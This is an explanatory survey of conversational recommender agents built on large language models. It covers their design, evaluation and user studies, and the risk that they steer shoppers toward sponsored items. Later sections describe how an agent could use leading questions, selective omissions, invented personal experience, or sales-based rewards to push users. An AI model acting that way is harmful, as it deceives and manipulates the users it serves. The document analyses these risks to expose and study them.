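# Conversational recommender agents built on large language models: interaction design, evaluation and the risks of persuasion

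## What a conversational recommender is and whose interests it serves

A conversational recommender is a system that suggests things to buy, watch, read or book during a conversation. The user says what they want, looks at a suggestion, and objects to it or narrows the request, and the system tries again. The newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Many of them are agents, meaning the model selects its own next step and can call tools such as a shop's catalogue search.

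The more familiar kind of recommender records what people do and shows each of them a ranked list, without any dialogue. It usually combines two methods. Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from other people's behaviour. The music service Last.fm, for example, compared a listener's history with everyone else's and played tracks that people with similar histories often played. Content-based filtering predicts from the features of the items. Pandora, another music service, described songs by hundreds of musical attributes and looked for songs similar to those a listener already liked.

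Both methods depend on a record of past behaviour, which is often missing or irrelevant. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a smartphone, which people buy so rarely that a shop may have no relevant history for a customer. What a person wants can also depend on a situation that the system cannot see. Many people also start without settled preferences and work out what they want as they learn what is available. A system that can ask questions can work around each of these problems. Researchers call this preference elicitation, a term that also covers learning from how a user reacts to a suggestion.

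Jannach and colleagues define a conversational recommender as software that "supports its users in achieving recommendation-related goals through a multi-turn dialogue". This excludes chatbots that only make conversation and voice assistants that answer a single restaurant request without retaining it for later turns. The dialogue can use buttons and forms instead of natural language, and for a long time the systems that worked were of this kind.

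Conversational recommenders date back to the late 1970s, when Elaine Rich designed a computerised librarian that asked readers about themselves and then suggested books. In the 1990s researchers built "critiquing" systems for the web, which showed an item early and let the user respond with a preset criticism such as "cheaper" or, for a laptop, "higher processor speed". Systems that accepted typed or spoken sentences followed in the 2000s, but were limited by the language technology of the time. The next step, described in *Conversational Recommendation* (Jannach and Chen, 2022), was to train models on recorded conversations. The best-known collection, ReDial, holds more than 10,000 dialogues in which paid volunteers recommended films to each other. The resulting systems performed poorly, and human judges found fewer than two thirds of the replies from two of them meaningful. This changed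 after 2022 with large language models, which could hold a conversation before being trained to recommend. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (Korikov and Sanner, 2024) treats this as a change in input, since users can now explain what they want and the recommender no longer has to guess from their purchases, views and clicks.

### The parties and their interests

At least four parties have a stake in what a conversational recommender suggests. The user wants an item that suits them. The operator is the company, such as an online shop or travel site, that deploys the agent and writes its system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. The seller makes or supplies the item. The model developer trains the underlying language model and charges for its use. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a shop sells its own brand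 or a developer runs a shopping assistant.

Suppose a customer asks an outdoor shop's agent for a rucksack for a week's walk. She will pay up to $150 and wants the lightest pack possible. Three packs are large enough. Pack A costs $90, weighs 1.1 kilograms and earns the shop $12. Pack B costs $140, weighs 1.6 kilograms and earns the shop $40. Pack C costs $130, weighs 1.4 kilograms and earns the shop $20, plus another $15 that its maker pays for each sale the agent makes.

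The interests of everyone involved partly overlap. Asking the customer how many nights she will be out helps her find a large enough pack and helps the shop avoid a return. Ruling out unsuitable products in a large catalogue also helps both. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists other possible benefits for shoppers: help in expressing a vague wish, help in thinking through trade-offs, and warnings about misleading claims. If the customer had wanted a sturdy pack for heavy loads, the most profitable pack might well have been the best one for her, and there would have been no conflict of interest.

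The parties' interests diverge at the last step, the choice among three packs that would all do. The customer should get A, given her stated wishes, but the shop earns most from B, and the maker of C has paid to promote it. Both B and C are "sponsored items", a term that covers any item that a seller has paid to promote or whose selection earns the operator extra money. The model's developer has no preference among the rucksacks, but it wants to keep the shop as a customer and to keep the public's trust in its models, and these two aims can conflict. Badly served customers usually go elsewhere, which gives shops a reason to serve them well. That check is weak here because B is a decent rucksack, and the customer may carry it happily for years without learning that she paid $50 more for a pack with an extra half a kilogram she had asked to avoid.

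Developers have planned for such conflicts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution that discusses how Claude should balance the interests of Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, assigns each instruction a level of authority so that the model can decide which to follow when OpenAI, the company deploying the model and the user disagree. Neither company lists sellers among these parties. A seller's wishes reach the model indirectly, through the operator's instructions or the product descriptions that the agent reads. Developers also have commercial interests of their own. Anthropic's constitution describes Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success", and Salvi and colleagues point out that language models are expensive to run and that usage has outpaced revenue, which makes advertising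 attractive to the companies that offer them.

### Persuasion, steering and manipulation

Three words for influence need to be kept apart, because an experiment that demonstrates one of them may show nothing about the others.

Persuasion is changing a person's choice through what one tells them, whether openly or covertly, truthfully or not. Some philosophers use the word only for influence by good reasons, which they also call rational persuasion. The broader sense is more practical for research because an experimenter can usually observe that a choice changed long before anyone can judge whether the reasons were good.

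Steering means moving a user towards an item for a reason other than how well it suits them. An agent that tells a customer pack A is the lightest that will hold a week's food is persuading, but not steering. It steers if it praises the hip belt on pack B because B earns more, even if everything it says about the hip belt is true. Putting B at the top of the list for the same reason may be enough to steer the customer, even if the agent says nothing about it.

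Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The most influential account in discussions of technology is *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, both of which the target can normally see. Lying is one way to manipulate on this account, but a manipulator can also exploit desires or mental shortcuts without creating a false belief. Some nudges, which are small changes to a setting that tilt people's choices, count as manipulation and others do not. Susser and colleagues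 regard a nutrition label as innocent and a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level as plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

The account fits people's actual complaint, which is that they feel played when they find out about the influence. It also suggests disclosure as an obvious remedy. If the operator told the user that an item is sponsored or that the agent has a commercial aim, the influence would no longer be hidden, and the manipulation would end.

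Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, thinks manipulation need not be hidden. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) collects cases in which the target can see it happening. A father tells his grown daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, although she sees what he is doing. A marketing expert nearing thirty starts to see advertisements for baby products and knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator once the buyer sees through him. Whether he has manipulated would then depend on the buyer's alertness, and the natural policy would be to train buyers and leave salesmen alone.

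One could reply that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed. Susser and colleagues say that attempted covertness is what matters, although they count manipulation as successful only if the target stays unaware. Klenk grants that defining manipulation by the attempt would avoid the objection about the salesman. But it would not help with the advertisements for baby products, because the advertiser need not be trying to hide anything from an expert who knows how the targeting works.

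His own proposal looks at how the influencer chooses a method. On this view, a person acts manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons there may be for doing so. A shop might sincerely believe that B is a fine rucksack and still manipulate customers, if it would use whatever sentence sold B, whether or not it told them anything relevant. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) extends the idea to automated systems by looking at the function of the influence. On this account, a recommender that displays items because they hold attention rather than because they inform is manipulative even if no employee meant to trick anybody.

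That extension matters a good deal for language models. An operator could tune its agent on sales records, keep whatever phrasing sells, and end up with guilt trips that nobody wrote. The definition by Susser and colleagues fits such a case awkwardly because it requires intent. Klenk's account is broad, however. He accepts that it covers parents who get a small child to do something without explaining why, so calling an influence manipulative does not yet settle that it is wrong. The account is also difficult for outside researchers to apply, because they have to know why the agent produced a given sentence. They can ask users whether they noticed an influence, but to learn the sentence's purpose they need the system prompt or the training objective, and companies rarely disclose either.

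The two accounts differ most over labels. If a shop labels pack C as sponsored and the customer understands the label, no manipulation remains on the hidden-influence account. The label may change nothing on Klenk's account, since the shop's sales talk can still show as little regard for her reasons as before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sets these positions among several others, including theories of manipulation as trickery and as pressure, and finds serious objections to each. Researchers who run experiments tend to combine elements of these theories. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) put more weight on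 the gap between stated and hidden intent, as when an assistant offers help but is really there to upsell. For recommenders, a workable definition of manipulation that covers both is steering that works by hiding the influence or bypassing the user's judgement. Klenk warns that when a definition contains an "or", a remedy for one half may leave the other untouched. For example, a disclaimer can expose a hidden sponsor but does little against a guilt trip.

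### Why advice and advertisement are hard to separate

Advertising pays for much of the web, and people have had decades to get used to it. A conversation changes where the advertisement appears. On a page of search results, a paid entry has its own space, and the search engine can label it. Users can scroll past it, install software that blocks it, or learn what such entries look like. Salvi and colleagues note that many people still have trouble recognising advertisements, but a regulator or researcher can identify where the paid entry begins and ends.

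The shop's agent might tell the customer, "For a week out I'd go with B, because the hip belt takes the weight off your shoulders and it will last you for years." No part of that sentence can be singled out as advertising. Both claims may be true, and a friend who knew about rucksacks might have said the same. If payment influenced the advice, it affected which pack the agent named, which merits it mentioned, and its omission of the extra half kilogram. The same model picks the products and words the answer, and it does both in the voice of an adviser. Measuring the influence of payment would require knowing what the agent would have said if the shop earned the same from all three packs.

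Newspapers faced a version of this problem long ago with "native" advertisements, which publishers design to read like articles. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to language models and distinguish two proposed designs. In one, advertisers bid for a place in the answer, such as a paragraph, which keeps the advertisement somewhat separate from the rest. In the other, they bid to shift the probabilities the model uses to choose each word or part of a word. Payment could then influence the whole answer, leaving no distinct passage to label. Advertisements in generated text are also harder to block. Conventional ad blockers recognise the web addresses that advertisements come from, but a blocker for generated text has only the wording to go by, and a discreet advertiser may ask only to be mentioned as one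 option among several.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers have studied these systems by about ten methods, and much confusion comes from using one method to answer a question that requires another. In system papers, engineers explain how the agent they built finds items and decides what to ask. User studies have people try an interface and show which questions and explanations they find helpful. Tests on recorded conversations measure how often a system names the item that the recording marks as right. They cannot show what would have happened if the system had asked its own question, so researchers also use simulated users, which are programs that play the customer through a whole dialogue. These simulations do not show whether real customers would behave the same way. Formal mathematical models establish what a profit-seeking operator would do under stated assumptions.

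Other methods address influence more directly. A randomised experiment, which assigns people by chance to a neutral agent or a selling one, can establish whether the agent caused a change in their choices. Tests of models without human shoppers show what a model does when an operator instructs or trains it to sell. Field experiments in online shops, where real customers spend their own money, can measure whether an agent raises sales, but seldom whether the buyers were better off. Observing deployed assistants shows what companies are doing now. Legal analysis addresses which of these practices the law already forbids, and what a customer or a regulator would have to prove.

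## How a language model runs a recommending conversation

Most conversational recommenders built on language models contain the same parts. *A Survey on LLM-powered Agents for Recommender Systems* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these into four modules. The profile module keeps a description of the user, and sometimes of the items as well. The memory module stores earlier exchanges and retrieves them when they are relevant. The planning module decides what to do next, such as asking a question or running a search. The action module carries out the decision, for example by querying the catalogue or writing a reply. One language model can do all four jobs with different instructions.

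### A conversation about headphones

Suppose a shop sells 400 kinds of headphones. A customer types that she needs a pair for long flights and wants to pay less than $150. The steps below follow published systems.

The agent starts by turning her sentence into a record it can search with. *Recommender AI Agent* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes InteRecAgent, an early system whose record covers what the user likes, what she dislikes, and what she expects from the current conversation. The paper also separates hard conditions, which a database can check, from soft ones, which it can't. "Under $150" is hard, while "for long flights" is soft because no product has a database field for it. The model has to use general knowledge to guess which features would suit long flights, such as noise cancelling and long battery life. A customer who mostly sleeps on planes might care more about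 padding.

Next the agent calls a search tool. A language model only produces text, so developers have it write the request in a fixed format that ordinary software can recognise and carry out. In *RecoAtlas* (2026), a testing and training environment for shopping agents, each call contains a short note on its purpose, the name of the tool, a query and the number of results wanted. In the headphone shop, a search for noise-cancelling headphones under $150 finds 62 products. The agent will choose what to show from these products, called the candidate set.

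The agent must now decide whether to suggest something or ask a question first. A question takes up the customer's time, but a suggestion made too early probably won't suit them. Older systems learned to make this decision separately from learning to write replies. In UNICORN, described in *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (2025), a single learned policy determined whether to ask, which attribute to ask about and which item to recommend. Language models can make the decision as they write. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Friedman, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) presents RecLLM, a Google prototype that recommends YouTube videos. If its model writes a line beginning with "Request:", the line goes to the recommendation engine, and a line beginning with "Response:" goes to the user. The developers taught the model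 when to write each kind by training it on a moderate number of handmade examples.

About 40% of the 62 headphones go over the ear and the rest go inside it, so the agent asks which the customer prefers. Either answer will shorten the list considerably.

Suppose a shopper wants over-ear headphones that don't press on her glasses. The agent treats "over-ear" as a hard condition, which leaves 24 products. It treats the preference about glasses as a soft condition and uses it to rank those 24, because many product pages don't mention glasses and a strict filter would remove good products along with bad ones. InteRecAgent leaves most of this work to conventional software. A database query applies the hard conditions, a similarity model finds items close to any that the user has named, and a ranking model trained on past behaviour sorts the remaining items. The list of candidates stays in a separate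 store, because long lists of product names fill up the language model's input and can make its answers worse. Each tool reads the list, shortens it and puts it back.

The agent should open the pages of the top few products before suggesting anything, since search results usually show little more than a title and a price. The top result turns out to have thick padding that muffles noise, but no electronic noise cancelling, so the agent drops it. It suggests pair P at $119 instead, explaining that P has noise cancelling, a 40-hour battery and soft pads that reviewers with glasses like.

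In RecLLM, the model that ranks the items also writes the explanations, as a by-product of comparing each item with the user's wishes. In *Chat-REC* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a conventional recommender picks the candidates. If the user asks why a film is on the list, ChatGPT writes an answer from the film's title and the user's profile and history. That answer may be a good argument for watching the film without being the reason the recommender picked it.

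The customer turns P down. She once owned a pair from the same maker that broke within a year, and she has remembered that she wants to plug her headphones into the screen on the plane. The agent adds the maker to her dislikes and a cable socket to the hard conditions, which leaves eleven products. It checks the best of them and suggests pair Q, which costs $139 and comes with a cable, and she buys it.

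Finally, the agent has to choose what to remember for her next visit. Her glasses and her bad experience with the maker will probably still matter. The $150 limit applied to this purchase, so the agent should not treat it as her budget for everything. InteRecAgent's headings help make this distinction because "expect" covers only the current request. When the history becomes too long for the model's input, the system condenses older conversations into a long-term profile and combines it with a short-term one.

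This is the customer's record after each turn:

| After | Must have | Would like | Dislikes | Products left | Agent's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first message | Under $150; noise cancelling (inferred) | Long battery life (inferred) | None yet | 62 | Ask whether over-ear or in-ear |
| Her answer | Under $150; noise cancelling; over-ear | Long battery life; no pressure on glasses | None yet | 24 | Check the top products, suggest P |
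| Her objection | Under $150; noise cancelling; over-ear; cable socket | Long battery life; no pressure on glasses | P's maker | 11 | Check again, suggest Q |
| Her purchase | Cleared | Over-ear; comfortable with glasses | P's maker | None | Save for the next visit |

### Recommending from memory or from a catalogue

In the simplest design, the model has no search tool. It reads the conversation and names items from its training data. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) lists this among the earliest uses of language models in conversational recommendation, and reports that ready-made models could outperform systems trained specifically for the task. This design works best for items that people have discussed at length online, such as well-known English-language films.

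Huang and colleagues tested the limits of this knowledge by comparing GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 directing InteRecAgent's tools. Another copy of GPT-4 played a user who had a target item in mind but couldn't name it, and the recommender had five turns to find it. For computer games, GPT-4 alone succeeded in 78% of conversations, and the version with tools in 87%. For beauty products, the figures were 15% and 54%. Beauty products have long, technical names, and most of the models invented items when they had to produce these names from memory. Because the simulated user knew the target, its hints may have been more useful than a real shopper's, but both versions of the recommender had that advantage.

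Uneven training data also tilts recommendations towards popular items. The data contains more text about widely discussed products, so these come up first when a model answers from memory. A good pair of headphones from a small maker might never appear. Searching a catalogue reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because purchase records also contain more information about popular products.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. The version of ChatGPT that Gao and colleagues used had no information from after September 2021, so it could not recommend newer films. They stored descriptions of new films outside the model, found the ones closest to the user's request and inserted them into the prompt. The problem is harder for shops, because prices and stock can change daily. Friedman and colleagues chose YouTube partly because no model could memorise its whole collection of videos. They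 list four ways for a model to search such a collection. It can write a title for software to look up, a list of concepts, or an ordinary search query. It can also produce an embedding, a string of numbers that represents the meaning of the conversation, which software compares with the embeddings of the items. This method needs much more training data, because the two sets of numbers have to match.

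Many systems therefore retrieve candidates first and let the language model choose among them. In Chat-REC, the conventional recommender supplies 20 films and ChatGPT cuts them to five. *ReGeS* (2025), which presents a later system, notes that rambling conversation makes the right items hard to retrieve and that similar candidates are hard to choose between.

In *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o lists of candidate films that tended to appeal to the same people as the films in the conversation. Using film requests from Reddit and the ReDial dialogues, they counted how often the model's recommendations included the films that people had actually recommended. On the Reddit requests, giving the model unfiltered lists generally made the results worse, because data on past behaviour ignores what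 the user has just asked for. For example, when one user wanted Brazilian films like *City of God*, only one of the similar films retrieved was Brazilian.

Asking the model to remove irrelevant films helped, but GPT-4o then tended to copy the remaining films to the top of its own list in the order it had received them. The researchers largely corrected this by having the model score every film and then sorting by score. With both steps, the system beat GPT-4o alone on both collections, with the largest gains for recent films. The copying may be the most important result for anyone concerned about steering, because whoever orders the candidates can influence the final recommendations without instructing the model, unless the developer corrects for it.

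### Dividing the work among several models

Some developers give the different jobs to separate models or to separate copies of the same model. Peng and colleagues describe MACRS, in which one agent asks questions, another recommends, a third makes small talk, and a planner coordinates them.

*Incorporating External Knowledge and Goal Guidance for LLM-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatCRS, a system in which one component looks up facts, another predicts what the system should do next, and a language model uses both results to write the reply. If a user says she loves a certain actor, the system lists the kinds of facts its knowledge base holds about that actor, such as star sign and films. The model picks the most useful kind, probably films, and the system retrieves them.

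The researchers tested ChatCRS on DuRecDial, a set of dialogues that draws on Chinese film websites. They used NDCG@10, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the right item gets closer to the top of a list of ten. ChatGPT alone scored 0.024 and ChatCRS scored 0.549. The knowledge base probably accounts for more of this gain than the division of labour, because ChatGPT reached 0.617 when the researchers gave it the correct facts. UniMIND, an older system trained on the full dataset, also did slightly better than ChatCRS, with 0.599. Such results depend heavily on the data, since on a second dataset, TG-Redial, ChatCRS scored only 0.031, though this was still far above ChatGPT's 0.001.

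### Training an agent to choose its moves

Developers can give a model written instructions on when to ask, search or suggest, but they can also train it to make these choices. In reinforcement learning, the model carries out many conversations, a scoring rule gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

*Reinforced Strategy Optimization for Conversational Recommender Systems via Network-of-Experts* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a planner that picks a strategy for each turn. Other models infer the user's preferences, retrieve facts and write the reply. The strategies come from research on how people recommend films to each other, and include asking for an opinion, giving facts about a film, complimenting the user's taste and claiming to share it. One strategy reads, "Share your own experience related to the recommended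 item." A person can do this honestly, but a language model has no such experience and would have to make it up.

During training, a language model rated the conversation after each turn, and these ratings served as the reward. The researchers then tested the system on INSPIRED, a set of 1,001 film dialogues. A judge model counted 98% of the conversations as successful, meaning that the user accepted a recommendation. However, the system recommended the intended film in only 53.5% of conversations, compared with 57.6% for a Llama model without this training. It did put the intended film first in 76% of cases, more than any other system in the comparison. Still, the gap between 98% and 53.5% suggests that a system can become better at getting users to accept recommendations than at finding what they want. Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the system's replies and judged the conversations, so it may have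 favoured its own style.

The study also measured persuasiveness. The formula compares the user's interest in seeing a film, before and after the conversation, with the interest they would have if they knew everything about it. A perfect score means the user ends up exactly as interested as they would be if fully informed, which is a sensible goal. But the formula doesn't allow the final interest to exceed the informed interest, so a system that oversold a film would lose no points.

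The newest of these designs, *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains the agent on the whole shopping conversation. The agent, a small model, can search, open product pages, look up a customer's long-term preferences, ask questions and recommend, in any order. A simulated customer explains what is wrong with each suggestion. The agent earns points for recommending a correct product, for searches that place a correct product near the top, and for using each kind of tool. It loses points for repeating a failed search or letting the conversation run too long.

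Training raised the number of product pages the model opened per conversation from 0.58 to 1.83, and the number of times it looked up the customer's preferences from 0.02 to 0.86. On a set of shopping queries, its final suggestion was right in 24.1% of cases, up from 21.2%. Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model without the training, was right in 40.4%. When the smaller model's first suggestion was wrong, it ended up suggesting the right product 4.3% of the time, up from 1.9% before training.

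### Forgotten wishes and unchecked products

Access to a catalogue largely solves the problem of invented items, because software can reject any suggestion without a valid product number. *RecoAtlas*, for example, requires a catalogue number and a written reason for every item. However, the reason is free text, so it can still describe features the product doesn't have.

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping Companion*, studied such mistakes at Alibaba, using 1.2 million real products from the online shop Lazada. They hid a customer's preferences in a long history of unrelated conversations. The agent had to find the preferences and then either recommend one matching product or put together a bundle that qualified for a voucher. Its four tools let it search and open past conversations and products. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded in 75% of the single-product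 tasks and 54% of the bundles.

The researchers examined 69 of GPT-5's failures. The most common errors were recommending products without checking their features and ignoring the requirement that everything in a bundle come from the same shop. The agent also sometimes invented a preference. It typically consulted the customer's history for only the first few turns, so an early mistake misdirected all its later searches. Supplying the relevant past conversations directly to the agent raised its overall success rate from 64.5% to 79%. Poor use of memory therefore explains about two fifths of the failures, and most of the rest happened after the agent had the right information.

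Success rose to 70% with a simpler aid, a simulated user who pointed out which preferences were wrong or missing but didn't give the right answers. The headphone shop could similarly show the customer her record and let her correct it before the agent searches.

### Where an outside interest can enter

Each step that helps the agent find a suitable product also gives someone else a chance to influence the result. Suppose the headphone shop earns most from pair R, which costs $149, meets all the hard conditions and presses on the customer's glasses. The shop, or R's maker, could promote R at eight points:

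1. The system prompt can instruct the model to favour R. In Chat-REC, the customer can't even see the part of the prompt that describes her.
2. The agent can choose a question that leads towards R. If R is the only pair with a hard travel case, asking how she protects her headphones on a trip makes the case seem important.
3. The search tool can leave Q out of the candidate set. A model that tries to serve the customer will then pick the best of what remains, which may be R.
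4. The search tool can put R at the top of the list. As Zhu and colleagues found, a model tends to repeat the order it receives, so R's maker could benefit from buying a higher place in the search results.
5. The wording can make R more attractive without any false claim. Compliments on the customer's taste would help to sell any pair, and the maker writes the product description that the agent reads and may repeat.
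6. The agent can omit the fact that R presses on glasses, or that Q costs $10 less.
7. The agent's memory can hold information that helps the shop more than the customer, for example that she usually gives in after a second suggestion. Yu and colleagues recommend letting customers inspect, correct and delete what an agent remembers about them.
8. The training reward can include sales, profit or time spent in the conversation. Peng and colleagues already describe planning as a balance between the user's immediate satisfaction and "long-term engagement goals". An agent that earns its reward from sales could learn to ask leading questions or leave out drawbacks on its own.

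## User studies of questions, explanations and interface

The developer of an agent like the one in the headphone shop has to decide whether the agent or the customer should lead the conversation, how many questions the agent should ask, and how long its product descriptions should be. User studies can inform these decisions.

*Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies published between 2017 and 2025, selected from 356 records. Ten concerned music or films and seven concerned online shopping. Only two used large language models. In one, 12 people kept daily diaries about a music assistant, and in the other, 27 people tried a film recommender with or without personalisation.

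Together, the 23 studies measured 71 different things. Satisfaction appeared in 18 studies, personalisation in nine, usefulness in seven and trust in six. Few of the 71 measures assessed whether users ended up with a better item. Twenty-one studies relied on participants' accounts of their experience, usually in a questionnaire at the end, and 12 recorded behaviour such as the number of turns. Mahmud and colleagues object that a rating at the end can't show where a conversation went wrong, and that few studies followed people over time. Neither of the language-model studies tracked reactions turn by turn or let users control how much the system wrote.

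Many researchers take their questions from standard questionnaires. The System Usability Scale and the User Experience Questionnaire work for any software, and the short form of the latter covers how clear, easy, interesting or exciting a product is. ResQue is specific to recommenders, and CRS-Que adapts its approach to conversational ones. The short version of CRS-Que has 18 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. The statements cover whether the suggestions were accurate and new, whether the system understood and adapted during the conversation, and whether people trusted the system, were satisfied and would use it again.

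"Accuracy" in these questionnaires means the user's impression of accuracy. A customer can give a rucksack full marks without knowing that the shop sells a lighter and cheaper one. *VOGUE* (2025), a collection of fashion-shopping conversations, comes closer to measuring the quality of the choice by asking shoppers whether they "made a well-justified final selection", but this is still their own judgement. Questions about commercial motives are less common. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), which compared 40 users of Amazon's assistant Rufus with simulated versions of them, did ask the users whether they worried about biased or sponsored recommendations.

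### Early comparisons with older recommenders

In *ChatGPT as a Conversational Recommender System*, Manzoor, Ziegler and colleagues (2024) showed 190 people excerpts from film conversations, each followed by a reply from either ChatGPT or an older system that retrieves ready-made answers. Participants rated how meaningful each reply was from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT averaged 4.13 compared with 3.47 for the older system. The participants never chatted with either system, so they were judging whether a film would suit a stranger.

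In *Large Language Models as Conversational Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2024) asked 160 regular users of a film website to compare a chatbot with the site's usual recommender. The chatbot ran on a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023. Users asked it for a film for a friend's birthday, films for a long trip, and something niche. They generally thought the chatbot explained its suggestions better, but found the usual recommender more varied, more trustworthy and closer to their tastes.

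This was a hard test for the chatbot because half of the users had rated between about 400 and 1,500 films on the site, while the chatbot had only their favourite genres and at most a dozen titles. The users who had rated the most films were also the least satisfied with the chatbot. The result probably reflects the small model and the missing rating history more than any weakness of conversation itself.

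### Who leads the conversation

In a shopping experiment by Ma and Ziegler (2024), 184 people used an assistant that either waited for requests or offered help unprompted, such as comparing products and checking details. Ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, but people who received offers used these aids far more, a difference that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

Kraus and colleagues (2024), also in the review, studied 21 people who chose restaurants in groups. Groups took about 12 minutes when the assistant led and 16 when it followed, but scored slightly higher on the task when it followed. Again, ratings did not differ significantly. With so few people, the differences in time and score are both uncertain.

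Users can tell a language model whether to guide the conversation with questions. In *Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems*, Yizhe Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 100 people use ChatGPT to find five books and five jobs. Half of them saw a suggested opening message telling ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time and adjust its recommendations to the answers. This group found the system easier to use (4.27 against 3.92 out of 5) and thought it explained its suggestions better (4.05 against 3.52). But the suggested message raised perceived accuracy and control for jobs and lowered them for books. The researchers think guidance helps more when a decision is complex and mistakes have serious consequences. People may also not want to answer a series of questions before choosing a book.

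The suggested message also asked ChatGPT to compare options, so the questions may not explain all of the benefit. It is also unclear whether people revealed more about themselves. Those given the message wrote about 68 more words per conversation on average, but the message itself is 68 words long.

### How many questions, and of what kind

The best experiment on the number of questions compares two questions with none. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York, with a list of fixed requirements. Half received a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

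In one task, participants had to buy a smart lock and have it working within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. Those who said yes could then get a lock that suited home installation but took two weeks to arrive.

The questions left people happier and less careful:

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
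| "Understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The rise in acceptance of sound recommendations is probably a real benefit, because people who answered questions got options that matched their answers, while the others got random options. Better matching may also explain part of the rise for flawed recommendations. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the flaw, people accepted it 66% of the time after questions and 57% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

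A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence of carelessness. Participants accepted the flawed paragraph 72% of the time when it dealt with something the assistant had asked about, and 59% when it dealt with something else. They may have considered a matter such as installation settled because they had just discussed it. If the same happens with real purchases, customers will be less likely to notice drawbacks in the matters an agent has asked about. However, the requirements in this experiment came from a script, and a real customer whose glasses hurt would probably remember to check for that.

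Only 17% of participants agreed that answering the two questions took extra effort, but a fifth or sixth question might be less welcome. Sun and colleagues found that people who had longer conversations with the film chatbot were less satisfied, although some may have kept talking because they hadn't found anything they liked. Users of the same chatbot also said it should do more to find out what they wanted.

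The best kind of question seems to change during a conversation. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people conversations in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to definite. Participants chose between a reply that asked about a feature, such as the genre of a film, and one that asked the user to pick between particular items. They mostly chose feature questions when the user's wishes were vague and item questions when those wishes were clearer. Only 21% thought feature questions would work in every situation, and only 25% thought item questions would.

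This fits the common experience that people can't describe what they want until they see two examples. But participants chose the question they would like the system to ask, and the study didn't test whether answering it led to better suggestions.

### Typing, buttons and product cards

Iovine and colleagues (2021), cited in the review, compared typed conversation, buttons and a mixture of the two. Typing required fewer questions than buttons but took longer, and the mixture produced the most accurate recommendations. For example, buttons suit a choice between over-ear and in-ear headphones, but a requirement such as "nothing that presses on my glasses" is easier to type.

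Language models can now build a suitable form during a conversation. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), six reviewers completed the same tasks through text or through an interface that the model generated. Tasks averaged 3.4 rounds with text and 1.2 with the generated interface. People can set several values in a form before they submit it, so fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less work. The tasks also did not involve recommendations.

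Direct comparisons of plain text with a row of product cards are hard to find. Some users of the film chatbot asked Sun and colleagues for posters and trailers, and requests for images would be even less surprising from people shopping for clothes. Cards also make it easier to compare prices, which a paragraph about one product can leave out.

### How long and how personal explanations should be

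Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) recommended films to 759 Americans in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*. One group got no explanation, another got one about the film alone, and a third got one that linked the film to others they had seen. The linked explanations made people more willing to watch the film. Mentioning more of the films they had seen helped further, although too much detail could feel redundant.

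The system had data on which films people had seen but not on whether they had liked them. A "personal" explanation could therefore recommend a film because it resembled one the reader had hated. The study also measured willingness to watch a film but not enjoyment afterwards. One of its measures of how well an explanation served people's needs was the statement "The text makes me want to watch this movie," so an explanation could score well on that measure simply by being persuasive.

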